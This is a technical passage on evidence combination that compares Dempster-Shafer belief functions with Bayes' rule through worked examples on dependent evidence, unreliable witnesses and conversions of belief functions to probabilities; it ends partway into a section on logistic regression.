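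Shenoy offers a more practical test, since few belief functions come with a description of their codes. Two belief functions are distinct if combining them does not count any uncertain knowledge twice. Suppose X is 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8, and Y always equals X. Multiplying the separate distributions of X and Y gives a probability of 0.64 that both are 1 and 0.32 that they differ. The correct values are 0.8 and 0. The distribution of Y comes entirely from what we know about X, so multiplying the two uses that knowledge twice.

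Shenoy considers models that consist of a network of variables, each with a belief function that depends on the variables directly before it. He concludes that the belief functions are distinct if and only if the conditional independences implied by the network hold. One of his examples uses the weather, the forecast, loading delays, maintenance and repairs at sea to predict how late a ship will arrive. The network implies that, once we know whether the crew did the maintenance, repairs are independent of the weather. If storms damage ships, this is false and the belief functions are not distinct. Shenoy's condition is much more definite than "entirely distinct bodies of evidence", but the modeller still has to know whether storms damage ships.

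### Repeated and overlapping evidence

Independence fails most obviously when the same evidence is used twice. If e₂ is e₁ again, the joint likelihood is P(e₁ | θ), and the ratio r(θ) is 1/P(e₁ | θ). This is constant only if e₁ is equally probable under every hypothesis that it does not rule out. Repeating evidence therefore distorts the posterior unless the evidence only excludes hypotheses. Combining m₁ with itself raises the belief in a from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the plausibilities of b and c from 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.0625. After combination with the prior, the probability of a is 0.851 instead of the correct 0.714.

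However, two belief functions with the same numbers can come from separate pieces of evidence. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* gives an example about the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. A forecast from the day before, a postcard written that day and a photograph in a journal might all support sunshine to the same degree.

More often, items of evidence overlap only in part. Daniel describes a physician who takes two X-rays in one session in case one is blurred. Suppose both seem to show a fracture. Each picture has a 0.2 chance of being too blurred to mean anything, independently of the other. There is also a 0.1 chance that an old injury caused what appears in both. A single picture therefore supports a fracture to degree 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Treating the two pictures as distinct evidence gives combined support of 1 − 0.28² ≈ 0.92.

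The better method is to separate the shared uncertainty from the rest. The three independent questions are then whether an old injury is responsible and whether each of the two pictures is blurred. The pictures establish a fracture if there is no old injury and at least one picture is sharp, so the belief should be 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.864. This belief cannot exceed 0.9 however many pictures the physician takes, whereas applying Dempster's rule to the separate pictures would give a belief that approaches certainty. Shafer recommended this kind of re-sorting for dependent evidence in a 1984 paper that was published in 2016. Shenoy also prefers it to changing the combination rule, because having several rules would require another rule for choosing between them.

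Daniel goes further and calls beliefs based on several sensors fully dependent if the sensors measure the same characteristic of a product, even when they work independently. Whether this is right depends on the question. If the question is the value of the characteristic, the sensors are like Johnson's two instruments, and their readings are conditionally independent given that value. If the question is whether the product is faulty, the readings are dependent given the hypothesis "faulty", because it covers many possible values of the characteristic. In the same way, e₁ and e₂′ were dependent given "not a".

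Re-sorting requires knowing how the items overlap. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, proposed the *cautious rule* for cases where the overlap is unknown, such as when combining the opinions of two experts who share some experience. The rule is idempotent, so combining a belief function with itself leaves it unchanged.

It works by breaking belief functions into simple support functions. Write A^w for the simple support function with mass 1 − w on A and w on the whole frame, so that a smaller weight w means stronger support. Under Dempster's rule, A^w₁ and A^w₂ combine into A^(w₁w₂). Any belief function with some mass on the whole frame has a unique decomposition of this kind, provided one allows weights above 1, which cancel support instead of adding it. The weights come from the commonalities:

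w(A) = ∏ Q(B)^((−1)^(|B| − |A| + 1)) over all B ⊇ A,

where |A| is the number of members of A. For m₁, the weight of {a} is Q({a,b}) · Q({a,c}) / [Q({a}) · Q(Θ)] = (0.5 × 0.25)/(1 × 0.25) = 0.5. The weight of {a,b} is also 0.5, and all other weights are 1. So m₁ is the combination of {a}^0.5 and {a,b}^0.5, while m₂ is simply {b,c}^0.5.

Dempster's rule multiplies the two weights for each set, while the cautious rule takes the smaller one. Combining m₁ with itself therefore leaves both of its weights at 0.5 under the cautious rule but reduces them to 0.25 under Dempster's rule. The decompositions of m₁ and m₂ have no set in common, so the two rules give the same result for this pair, and combining that result with the prior gives the Bayesian posterior.

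When items of evidence support the same set, the cautious rule keeps only the stronger support. For the two X-rays it gives 0.72, the same as for one X-ray, whereas the correct value is 0.864 and Dempster's rule gives 0.92. The cautious rule disagrees with Bayes' rule on conditionally independent evidence of this kind because it ignores support that a Bayesian would count.

The cautious rule can also count part of the same evidence twice when two experts encode it differently. The non-nested alternative to m₁ encodes e₁ equally well for a Bayesian, but its decomposition is {a,b}^0.25 and {a,c}^0.5. If one expert uses m₁ and another uses this alternative, the cautious rule gives weights of 0.5 to {a}, 0.25 to {a,b} and 0.5 to {a,c}. The plausibilities of a, b and c become 1, 0.25 and 0.125. Combined with the prior, these give a probability of 0.833 for a, instead of 0.714.

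## Partially reliable witnesses under both theories

Even when items of evidence are independent, Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' rule only if each item's singleton plausibilities are proportional to its likelihoods. This condition usually fails in the standard example of Dempster-Shafer theory, the testimony of a witness who may be unreliable.

In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) imagines that a friend, Betty, tells him a tree limb fell on his car. He assigns a probability of 0.9 to her being reliable. If she is reliable, a limb fell, and if she isn't, one may have fallen anyway. Her testimony therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that none did. In general, if a witness who is reliable with probability s reports H, the mass function puts s on H and 1 − s on the whole frame.

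### Hooper's rule

Suppose Sally, who is also reliable with probability 0.9, independently says the same thing. Their testimony fails to establish H only if both are unreliable, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the combined belief is 0.99. For any two agreeing witnesses, Dempster's rule gives

Bel(H) = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂).

This formula is much older than Dempster's rule. The churchman George Hooper explained it in terms of money in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in 1699. Suppose someone tells you that you have come into £1200, and you would pay at most a sixth of that to insure against the report being false. The report is then worth as much to you as a certain £1000, or 5/6 of certainty. A second, equally credible witness supplies 5/6 of the missing £200, which brings the total to 35/36 of certainty. A third brings it to 215/216.

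Hooper had another rule for hearsay, where one person passes on what another said. Both must be reliable, so their credibilities multiply, and two people with credibility 5/6 each give 25/36. Hooper used both rules to assess oral traditions. A story that loses 1/18 of its credibility every twenty years falls to about 1/2 after 240 years, but ten separate lines of transmission that agree, each with credibility 1/2, raise it to 1023/1024. Shafer (1986), in *The combination of evidence*, dates Hooper's work to the 1680s and treats it as the simplest case of combining evidence with belief functions in a non-Bayesian way.

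### What an unreliable witness would say

Hooper's rule needs neither a prior nor any assumption about what unreliable witnesses say. A Bayesian needs both. Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, compare several models of a witness. In a common Bayesian one, a reliable witness reports H if it is true and denies it if it is false, while an unreliable witness reports H with probability q whatever the truth. The likelihoods of a report of H are

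P(report | H) = s + (1 − s)q

P(report | not-H) = (1 − s)q

and their ratio is

[s + (1 − s)q] / [(1 − s)q] = 1 + s / [(1 − s)q].

As shown earlier, the simple support function has a ratio of 1/(1 − s), which equals 1 + s/(1 − s). For any s strictly between 0 and 1, the two ratios are therefore equal only if q = 1, which means that an unreliable witness always reports H. Haenni and Hartmann call such a source a "yes-man".

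For s = 0.9, the strength of a report varies greatly with what the witness does when unreliable:

| When unreliable, the witness | P(report \| H) | P(report \| not-H) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| always says the opposite of the truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| always reports H (q = 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| reports H half the time (q = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| reports H one time in 100 (q = 0.01) | 0.901 | 0.001 | 901 |

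The belief function always gives a ratio of 10. This understates the strength of the evidence if an unreliable witness ignores the truth and might have said something else, and slightly overstates it if the witness lies.

The condition q = 1 comes from assuming that a reliable witness always reports H when it is true. But a reliable Betty might see the fallen limb and forget to mention it. If she would mention it with probability t, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 + st/[(1 − s)q], and the two theories agree when q = t, meaning that an unreliable Betty is as likely to say that a limb fell as a reliable Betty who knows that one did. Even this condition is implausible for most specific reports, since an unreliable person could say many other things.

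Shafer's two analyses of which part of his house came first illustrate the difference. Some stubs in the attic looked like old rafters. In the belief-function analysis, he assigned the stubs a support of 0.8 for the hypotheses they favoured, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5. In the Bayesian analysis, he assigned them a likelihood ratio of 100. The two are consistent only if q is about 0.04, meaning that stubs with no bearing on the question would have only about a 4% chance of looking like this. Five items of evidence together gave a belief of 0.98 that the part with the concrete floor came first. Shafer also gives 0.98 as the Bayesian posterior, but the numbers in his table add up to 0.9998.

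Belief functions can also take q into account. Haenni and Hartmann start with a mass function that covers both the hypothesis and the report, then condition it on the report, which rules out the case in which the witness was unreliable and would have denied H. The mass on H rises from s to s/[s + (1 − s)q], which is 0.947 for s = 0.9 and q = 0.5. The new mass function has a likelihood ratio of 19, as in the Bayesian model. The simple support function leaves q out because it represents a witness whose behaviour when unreliable is unknown.

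Denials cause a further problem for the q = 1 interpretation. A yes-man never denies H when unreliable, so a denial would prove that H is false. But the belief function for a denial puts 0.9 on not-H and 0.1 on the whole frame, which gives a ratio of only 10 against H. A Bayesian witness who is reliable with probability 9/11, or about 0.82, and otherwise tosses a fair coin gives a ratio of 10 in both directions, and in this sense is equivalent to a belief-function witness with a reliability of 0.9.

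### Adding a prior

Betty's and Sally's reports together give a belief of 0.99 that a limb fell. Suppose we also have good evidence that limbs fall on only 1% of cars parked in that spot. Dempster's rule can combine this prior with the two reports. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and each report multiplies them by 10, so the posterior odds are 100 to 99 and the probability that a limb fell is about 0.50. The probability would be 0.09 with one report and 0.91 with three.

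The prior also lowers the probability that at least one witness was reliable from 0.99 to 0.497, because combining it with the reports rules out the cases in which a witness was reliable but no limb fell. The remaining 0.005 or so of the posterior probability that a limb fell comes from the possibility that both witnesses were unreliable and a limb fell anyway.

With a prior of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the posterior would be 0.990, almost the same as the belief. Treating the belief of 0.99 as a probability is therefore much like assuming a prior of 0.5 that the limb had fallen. The posterior also depends on q. With a prior of 0.01 and q = 0.5, the two reports give a posterior of 0.78.

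### Witnesses who contradict each other

Now suppose Betty says that a limb fell and Sally says that none did. They cannot both be reliable, so Dempster's rule discards that case and divides the others by 0.19:

| Case | Probability before | Probability after | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reliable | 0.81 | 0 | impossible |
| Only Betty reliable | 0.09 | 9/19 | a limb fell |
| Only Sally reliable | 0.09 | 9/19 | no limb fell |
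| Neither reliable | 0.01 | 1/19 | nothing |

The belief that a limb fell is 9/19 ≈ 0.474 and the plausibility is 10/19 ≈ 0.526. The claim that no limb fell has the same belief and plausibility. For witnesses with different reliabilities s₁ and s₂, *Weighing Evidence* (Shafer and Tversky, 1983) gives the belief in the first witness's claim as s₁(1 − s₂)/(1 − s₁s₂).

When there is a prior, the two reports cancel. Betty's report multiplies the odds by 10 and Sally's divides them by 10, so a prior of 1% stays at 1%. The reports also cancel in the Bayesian model if unreliable witnesses report H half the time. But if they report H 90% of the time, Betty's report has a likelihood ratio of 11 in favour of a fallen limb and Sally's has one of 91 against it. Sally's report is stronger evidence because an unreliable witness would rarely make it.

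Haenni and Hartmann point out that, when there is a prior, the belief-function result depends only on the difference between the number of positive and negative reports. Ten positive reports and no negative ones have the same effect as 1,010 positive and 1,000 negative. Without a prior, the total number also matters. Two witnesses on each side, each with reliability 0.9, give a belief of 0.497 and a plausibility of 0.503, a much narrower gap than with one witness on each side.

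### Randomly coded messages

Under belief functions, a lone witness's reliability stays at 0.9 after we hear the report, and this needs a justification. Shafer and Tversky compare the witness to a machine with two modes. In one mode it broadcasts only truths, and in the other nobody can predict what it will do. The mode is random, with probability s for the truthful one. We can therefore take a message at face value with probability s, and otherwise it carries no information.

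A machine that sends two messages can produce a consonant belief function. Suppose it first sends "a or b" and then "a". It is unreliable from the start with probability 1/4. If it is reliable for the first message, it becomes unreliable before the second with probability 1/3. The machine is therefore reliable for both messages with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, for only the first with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and for neither with probability 1/4. These probabilities are the masses that m₁ in the running example assigns to {a}, {a,b} and Θ, respectively.

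Shafer's comparison of evidence to a *randomly coded message*, described above, covers all belief functions. In the version from his reply to his critics, Betty chooses a true statement about the question, and Sally encodes it with a randomly chosen code. If a code decodes the message to an impossible statement, Sally cannot have used it, so we drop that code and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

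Apart from this rescaling, the message doesn't change the probabilities of the codes, because Betty chose her statement without knowing anything about the codes. If she had known them, she could have picked a statement that most of the codes would turn into a falsehood. Shafer describes continuing to believe these probabilities as in the spirit of Fisher's fiducial argument, which also carries probabilities from before an observation to after it.

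In the fallen limb example, the 0.9 comes from Shafer's experience with witnesses like Betty, none of whom had ever told him that something had fallen on his car. His experience is therefore evidence about how often such people are reliable, but not about how often limbs fall or how often unreliable people say they did.

### Does the report change the witness's reliability?

A Bayesian would object that what a witness says is itself evidence about whether the witness is reliable. If h is the prior probability of H, the probability that the witness is reliable after reporting H is

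P(reliable | report) = sh / [sh + (1 − s)q].

With s = 0.9, h = 0.01 and q = 0.5, Betty's report of a fallen limb lowers the probability that she is reliable from 0.9 to 0.15, because reliable people seldom report fallen limbs, since limbs seldom fall. If Sally then says the same thing, the probability recovers to 0.74, and a third agreeing witness raises it to 0.93, above the original 0.9. It rises because unreliable witnesses who guess would seldom all agree on something improbable. With belief functions and no prior, Betty's reliability stays at 0.9 however many witnesses agree with her.

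The formula also shows that a Bayesian would leave the reliability at s exactly when q = h, so that an unreliable witness is as likely to report H as a reliable one. A reliable witness reports H only when it is true, which has probability h. This condition differs from q = 1, and the difference can be large.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects. A witness names one of them, and an unreliable witness would pick a name at random. Then q and h are both 0.01, and the witness is still reliable with probability 0.9 after naming someone. The probability that the named suspect is guilty is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. But if we put mass 0.9 on the named suspect and 0.1 on the whole frame, and combine this with the uniform prior by Dempster's rule, we get only 0.092. To get 0.901, we need the likelihood ratio of 901 from the table above, which requires a mass of about 0.999 on the named suspect.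 So the witness's reliability can be the wrong mass to use even when the report leaves that reliability unchanged.

Shafer discussed the objection when considering a model by the computer scientist Enrique Ruspini, which conditions the witness's reliability on what she said. This requires probabilities for whether a limb fell and for what Betty would say. Shafer accepted that someone whose model includes these probabilities cannot ignore them when assessing her reliability, and that it would then be hard to explain why anyone should care whether the evidence proves H rather than whether H is true. But he said there was no evidence for these probabilities, and that without evidence they do not exist.

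The disagreement is therefore about when such probabilities are available. In the car example, Shafer's position is hard to defend for the prior, because most people know that limbs rarely fall on any particular car. It is more convincing for q, because few people could say how often an unreliable friend would invent this particular story.

### Fred and the thermometer

Shafer (1985), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with a man called Fred, who speaks truthfully 80% of the time and says whatever comes into his head the other 20%. Fred's announcement that the streets are slippery gives a belief of 0.8 that they are and 0 that they are not.

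A Bayesian needs two more numbers: the prior probability p that the streets are slippery, and the probability a that a careless remark by Fred happens to be true. The posterior is then

(0.8p + 0.2pa) / [0.8p + 0.2pa + 0.2(1 − p)(1 − a)].

If Fred is reliable with probability 0.8, the Bayesian posterior for his claim depends on its prior probability, p, and on the probability that his careless remarks are true, a. When p and a are both 0.5, the posterior is 0.9. When p is 0.1 and a is still 0.5, it is 0.5. The belief function gives a plausibility ratio of 5 between the claim and its negation. The Bayesian likelihood ratio equals 5 only if a = 1/6, which means that Fred's careless remarks are usually false.

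Shafer thinks that a may be a weaker point in the Bayesian argument than p, because people often have some other evidence about the streets but no idea how often Fred's careless remarks turn out to be true. He argues that nothing about these remarks resembles a game of chance, so there is no correct probability to find. He therefore rejects as "fundamentally misguided" the reply that the formula still gives the correct probability, even if nobody knows what it is, and that this probability almost certainly isn't 0.8.

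Shafer then adds a thermometer, which shows 31 degrees Fahrenheit. Traffic would keep ice from forming on the streets at that temperature, so if the thermometer works, the streets are not slippery. It has a 99% chance of working. Fred has not been near it, so Shafer first treats his reliability and the thermometer's as independent. In a second version, Fred has regular access to the thermometer and would probably know if it were broken, and he tends to let his imagination run free when something is wrong. Shafer now gives Fred a 90% chance of being careless if the thermometer is broken. The overall chances are still 80% that Fred is reliable and 99% that the thermometer works.

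| Fred | Thermometer | Independent: before | After | Dependent: before | After | Streets slippery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | working | 0.792 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 | impossible |
| truthful | broken | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| careless | working | 0.198 | 0.95 | 0.191 | 0.95 | no |
| careless | broken | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.045 | unknown |

In both versions, the belief that the streets are not slippery is 0.95. The belief that they are slippery falls from 0.04 in the independent version to 0.005 in the dependent one, because Fred is now usually careless when the thermometer is broken. Dempster's rule applied to the two separate belief functions would give 0.04 in both versions. Shafer gets the correct value for the dependent version by assigning probabilities to the four cases directly.

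However, combining either result with a prior gives the same posterior, as it did with the witness who was also the cleaner. In both versions, the streets can be slippery only if the thermometer is broken, which has a probability of 0.01, and safe only if Fred was careless, which has a probability of 0.2. The singleton plausibilities are therefore in the ratio 1 to 20, and a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 1/21, or about 0.048, that the streets are slippery.

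This again assumes that an unreliable source is as likely to give its report as a reliable source is when the report is true. Suppose instead that a careless Fred says "slippery", and a broken thermometer reads too warm for ice, each only half the time. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of slippery streets is then 0.043 in the independent version and 0.027 in the dependent one, so the dependence changes the Bayesian posterior too.

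## Combining evidence without a prior, and turning the result into probabilities

Without a prior or some other Bayesian belief function, Dempster's rule usually gives each hypothesis an interval from belief to plausibility, such as 1/3 to 2/3 for a under m₁ ⊕ m₂ in the running example. Bayes' rule needs a prior to produce a posterior that can be compared with these intervals.

As with m₁ alone, a Bayesian's posterior can fall outside the intervals. For example, a prior of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives a posterior of 0.923 for a.

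One can make some decisions with the intervals alone. A bet that pays €12 if a is true has a lower expected value of €4 and an upper one of €8. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews rules that rank options by one value or the other, which amounts to pessimism or optimism. In its example of four investments, the one that comes second on the lower values comes last on the upper values. Many researchers instead convert the belief function into probabilities and maximise expected utility. Two common conversions give different results for m₁ ⊕ m₂:

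| Hypothesis | Belief | Plausibility | Normalised plausibility | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.472 |
| b | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.389 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.139 |

### Normalised plausibility and the uniform prior

The *normalised singleton plausibility* N(m) divides each singleton plausibility by their sum:

N(m)(θ) = pl(θ) / Σ pl(θ′) over all θ′ in the frame.

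If the items of evidence are conditionally independent and each has likelihood encoding, N(m₁ ⊕ … ⊕ mₙ) is the Bayesian posterior for a uniform prior. To prove this, recall that singleton plausibilities multiply under Dempster's rule. The combined plausibility of θ is therefore a constant times P(e₁ | θ) · … · P(eₙ | θ). Normalising removes the constant, and what remains is Bayes' rule with equal priors. ∎

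In the running example, the products of the likelihoods are 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12, which rescale to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Normalising also commutes with combining, which means that the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

N(m₁ ⊕ m₂) = N(m₁) ⊕ N(m₂).

For the proof, let u be the uniform distribution on the frame. By the agreement theorem, u ⊕ m is proportional to the singleton plausibilities of m, so N(m) = u ⊕ m. Also, u ⊕ u = u, because squaring equal numbers leaves them equal. Therefore

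N(m₁) ⊕ N(m₂) = u ⊕ m₁ ⊕ u ⊕ m₂ = u ⊕ m₁ ⊕ m₂ = N(m₁ ⊕ m₂). ∎

For example, N(m₁) is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and N(m₂) is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Multiplying these and rescaling gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 again.

The proof shows that normalising a belief function is the same as combining it with a uniform prior. A better prior can still be applied later, because multiplying by the uniform prior changes only the scale. For example, multiplying the normalised values 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 by a prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling gives the correct posterior of 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111. Starting from the pignistic probabilities instead gives 0.620, 0.307 and 0.073.

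*A computationally efficient approximation of Dempster-Shafer theory* (Voorbraak, 1988) introduced N(m) as the "Bayesian approximation" of a belief function. Voorbraak wanted to make belief functions practical for expert systems, and argued that in many applications using the approximation in place of the original would not essentially change the result. Because of the commutation property, the approximation gives the exact normalised plausibilities of the final result and loses only the width of the intervals.

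Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, went further and called N(m) an equivalent probability model, though they acknowledged that the conversion can lose information. For example, with three hypotheses, a vacuous belief function and a uniform distribution both give each hypothesis a probability of 1/3 after conversion, although the first represents ignorance and the second represents knowledge that the chances are equal.

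Their main argument is that a conversion should respect Dempster's rule. They list four properties it should have. The first is that it should commute with the rule, so that combining and converting give the same result in either order. The second is that a belief function unchanged by combination with itself should become a probability distribution that is also unchanged by combination with itself. The other two concern the limit when a belief function is combined with itself repeatedly. The probabilities should converge on the most plausible hypothesis, or be shared equally if several are tied. Normalised plausibility has all four properties, and pignistic probability has none.

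Cobb and Shenoy's conjecture that no other conversion has these properties is false as stated, because squaring the plausibilities before normalising them also satisfies all four. But squaring changes belief functions that are already probability distributions. If a conversion T must leave probability distributions unchanged, commutation alone makes it unique. Since u ⊕ m is a probability distribution, T(u ⊕ m) = u ⊕ m = N(m). By commutation, T(u ⊕ m) is also T(u) ⊕ T(m) = u ⊕ T(m) = T(m), so T(m) = N(m).

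### Smets's pignistic transformation

Philippe Smets, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, proposed dividing the mass on each set equally among its members:

BetP(θ) = Σ m(A)/|A| over all A containing θ.

Hypothesis a gets all of the 1/3 that m₁ ⊕ m₂ assigns to {a}, half of the 1/6 on {a,b} and a third of the 1/6 on Θ, for a total of 17/36, or about 0.472.

*Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013; first published in 1990) distinguishes the *credal* level, where people hold beliefs, from the *pignistic* level, where they make decisions. Belief functions can represent the beliefs at the credal level. "Pignistic" comes from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. Smets accepted the Bayesian argument that coherent decisions require probabilities, but only at the pignistic level. Someone whose betting rates are not probabilities is open to a *Dutch book*,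 a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

The choice of formula comes from a linearity requirement. Suppose a random device selects one of two situations, the first with probability α. One can convert the belief function for each situation into probabilities and then average these with weights α and 1 − α, or average the belief functions first with the same weights and then convert the result. Smets required both methods to give the same answer, and argued (Smets, 2005) that anyone who accepts expected utility theory has to accept this requirement.

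For belief functions, the proof that only BetP meets the requirement is short. Any mass function is an average, with weights m(A), of functions that each put all their mass on one set A. By linearity, it is enough to know how to convert those. Smets also assumed that impossible hypotheses get probability 0 and that renaming the hypotheses makes no difference. The members of A must therefore share the probability equally. ∎

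The assumption about names is necessary as well as linearity, although *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* presents linearity alone as sufficient. For example, a rule that gives the mass on each set to its alphabetically first member is linear, but its result depends on the names.

BetP does not commute with Dempster's rule. It converts m₁ to 0.708, 0.208 and 0.083, and m₂ to 0.167, 0.417 and 0.417. Combining these probabilities gives 0.493, 0.362 and 0.145, whereas applying BetP to m₁ ⊕ m₂ gives 0.472, 0.389 and 0.139. BetP is the only conversion that meets Smets's requirements, and Cobb and Shenoy require a conversion to commute with Dempster's rule, so no conversion can meet both sets of requirements.

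### Two test cases

Cobb and Shenoy discuss an example by Smets and Robert Kennes. A mafia boss has three assassins, Peter, Paul and Mary. He tosses a fair coin and sends Mary if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he sends one of the men, and nobody knows how he chooses between them. The mass function has 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. BetP gives Mary 1/2 and each man 1/4. All three have a plausibility of 0.5, so N gives each of them 1/3, although the coin gave Mary a chance of 1/2.

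Suppose Peter then turns out to have a perfect alibi. Dempster's rule and conditioning the normalised plausibilities both give Mary and Paul 1/2 each. Conditioning the pignistic probabilities gives Mary 2/3 and Paul 1/3, and Cobb and Shenoy count this disagreement with Dempster's rule against the pignistic transformation.

But the coin helped to determine who the killer was, so the mass function is an incomplete prior, or in Halpern and Fagin's terms a generalised probability. If the boss sends Paul with probability p after tails, the probability that Mary did it, given Peter's alibi, is 1/(1 + p), which can be anything from 1/2 to 1. Dempster's rule gives the lowest value. The example is therefore a poor test of how to convert evidence. Cobb and Shenoy themselves think BetP is the right conversion for upper and lower probabilities, but they say one should not use Dempster's rule with those.

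They also answer the objection that someone who bets on Mary at a probability of 1/3 would lose money in the long run. They reply that a user of BetP would also lose if the boss always preferred Peter to Paul. But the two cases differ somewhat, because the bettor knows that the coin is fair but knows nothing about the boss's preferences.

In their other main example, which does concern evidence, thirty sensors report whether a target is a friend or a foe. Eleven have a 99% chance of working, and ten of these report a friend. The other nineteen have a 90% chance of working, and eighteen of these report a foe. Nobody knows what a broken sensor would report. Dempster's rule makes a friend about ten times as plausible as a foe, and combining the thirty normalised plausibilities gives the same ratio. Combining the thirty pignistic distributions instead makes a foe about eleven times as probable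 as a friend.

The reversal comes from splitting the mass on {friend, foe} equally between friend and foe for each sensor. This raises the likelihood ratio of a good sensor's report from 100 to 199 and that of a poorer sensor's report from 10 to 19. Each report's ratio nearly doubles, so the combined evidence shifts towards foe, which more reports favour. A Bayesian model of a witness who tosses a fair coin when unreliable gives the same likelihood ratios. If broken sensors give random reports, a Bayesian with equal priors should therefore conclude "foe", and the simple support functions understate the strength of each report.

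Smets would not have combined the pignistic distributions in any case, because he held that one should combine all the evidence at the credal level and convert the result to probabilities only when a decision is due. BetP also gives a probability of 0.909 for a friend when used this way. Cobb and Shenoy object that people make decisions while evidence is still arriving, and that their decisions affect what they learn next, so people cannot keep the two levels apart. Cobb and Shenoy later made the weaker claim, in *On the plausibility transformation method for translating belief function models*, that BetP's results appear inconsistent with Dempster's rule in some examples.

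### When normalised plausibility falls below belief

The pignistic probability of a hypothesis always lies between its belief and its plausibility, because it includes all of the hypothesis's own mass and part of the mass on larger sets that contain it. Normalised plausibility never exceeds plausibility, but it can fall below belief, as it did for Mary.

In general, let a frame have n hypotheses, with mass s on one of them and 1 − s on the set of all the others. The first hypothesis has belief s and plausibility s. Each of the other n − 1 has plausibility 1 − s. The normalised plausibility of the first is

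s / [s + (n − 1)(1 − s)] = s / [1 + (n − 2)(1 − s)].

With more than two hypotheses and s strictly between 0 and 1, the denominator is greater than 1, so the result is less than s. It approaches 0 as n grows. For s = 0.9 and n = 112, as in the second version of Hunter's lottery, the result is 0.075.

Smets used a frame of 70 hypotheses to argue against normalised plausibility. The mass is 0.30 on h₁, 0.01 on h₂ and 0.69 on the set of all hypotheses except h₁. BetP gives 0.30 to h₁, 0.02 to h₂ and 0.01 to each of the rest. The plausibility is 0.30 for h₁, 0.70 for h₂ and 0.69 for each of the rest, so normalised plausibility gives h₁ a probability of 0.006 and h₂ more than twice that. Cobb and Shenoy reply that combining 500 independent items of evidence with this mass function would put almost all the mass on h₂.

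The calculation is correct, but it doesn't settle what to believe after one item. With enough independent evidence of this kind, a Bayesian would become almost certain of h₂ from any positive prior, including one that initially makes h₁ the most probable hypothesis. For example, a prior of 0.5 on h₁, with the rest divided equally, gives h₁ a probability of 0.303 after one item and each of the others about 0.01, which is close to BetP. A uniform prior gives h₁ only 1/70, and the evidence lowers that to 0.006. People who find 0.006 absurd probably don't think h₁ started at 1/70.

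### Dividing the frame differently

Both conversions depend on how finely the frame divides the possibilities. Suppose we split c into c₁ and c₂, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. As Denœux explains, moving to a finer frame loses no information, and the belief and plausibility of c stay at 0 and 1/3. The probabilities change:

| Probability of c | Three hypotheses | After splitting c |
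|---|---|---|
| Normalised plausibility | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Uniform prior and Bayes' rule | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Pignistic probability | 0.139 | 0.194 |

The first two rows are equal because c₁ and c₂ each have the full plausibility of c, just as each has a full share of a uniform prior. BetP changes less because splitting c only increases the combined share that c₁ and c₂ receive from the sets that contain them.

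The equality fails if we merge hypotheses that the evidence does distinguish. If we replace b and c by "not a", both a and "not a" have plausibility 2/3, so the normalised plausibility of a rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A Bayesian who gives a and "not a" equal priors and splits the prior of "not a" equally between b and c gets a posterior of 0.571 for a. The results differ because the likelihood of a group is an average over its members, whereas its plausibility is at least that of its most plausible member. Cobb and Shenoy found the same kind of discrepancy in a frame with two variables. One value of the variable of interest gets 0.588 if they drop the other variable before normalising and 0.625 if they drop it afterwards.

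An old objection to uniform priors is that they depend on the frame. Denœux (2017), in *Introduction to belief functions*, illustrates this with a mixture of wine and water in which the ratio of wine to water is known only to lie between 1/3 and 3. If all values of this ratio are equally probable, the probability that it is at most 2 is 5/8. If all values of the ratio of water to wine are equally probable, the same event has probability 15/16. A vacuous belief function gives the event belief 0 and plausibility 1 whichever ratio is used. Normalising its plausibilities gives a uniform distribution, so the event's probability again depends on the choice of ratio.

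Smets dealt with this dependence by defining pignistic probabilities relative to a *betting frame*, the set of alternatives being bet on. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) applies the method when we know only that a probability distribution belongs to a certain set. If the betting frame is the set of possible distributions, BetP again gives the same result as assuming a uniform prior over them.

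The choice of betting frame can affect decisions. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) objects that someone using the pignistic criterion may prefer a dominated option. This can happen if one divides the mass among outcomes rather than states. Suppose we know nothing about which of three states is true. One option pays €10, €10 and €0 in the three states, and another pays €10, €9 and €0, so the first is never worse. Dividing the mass equally among the distinct outcomes values the first option at €5, the average of 10 and 0, and the second at €6.33, the average of 10, 9 and 0. Dividing it equally among the states values them at €6.67 and €6.33, which ranks them correctly.

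### Logistic regression and softmax

Normalised plausibilities also turn up in ordinary statistics and machine learning. *Logistic regression* estimates the probability that an object belongs to one of two classes, θ₁ and θ₂, from its measured features φ₁, …, φ_J:

P(θ₁) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁φ₁ + … + β_Jφ_J))].

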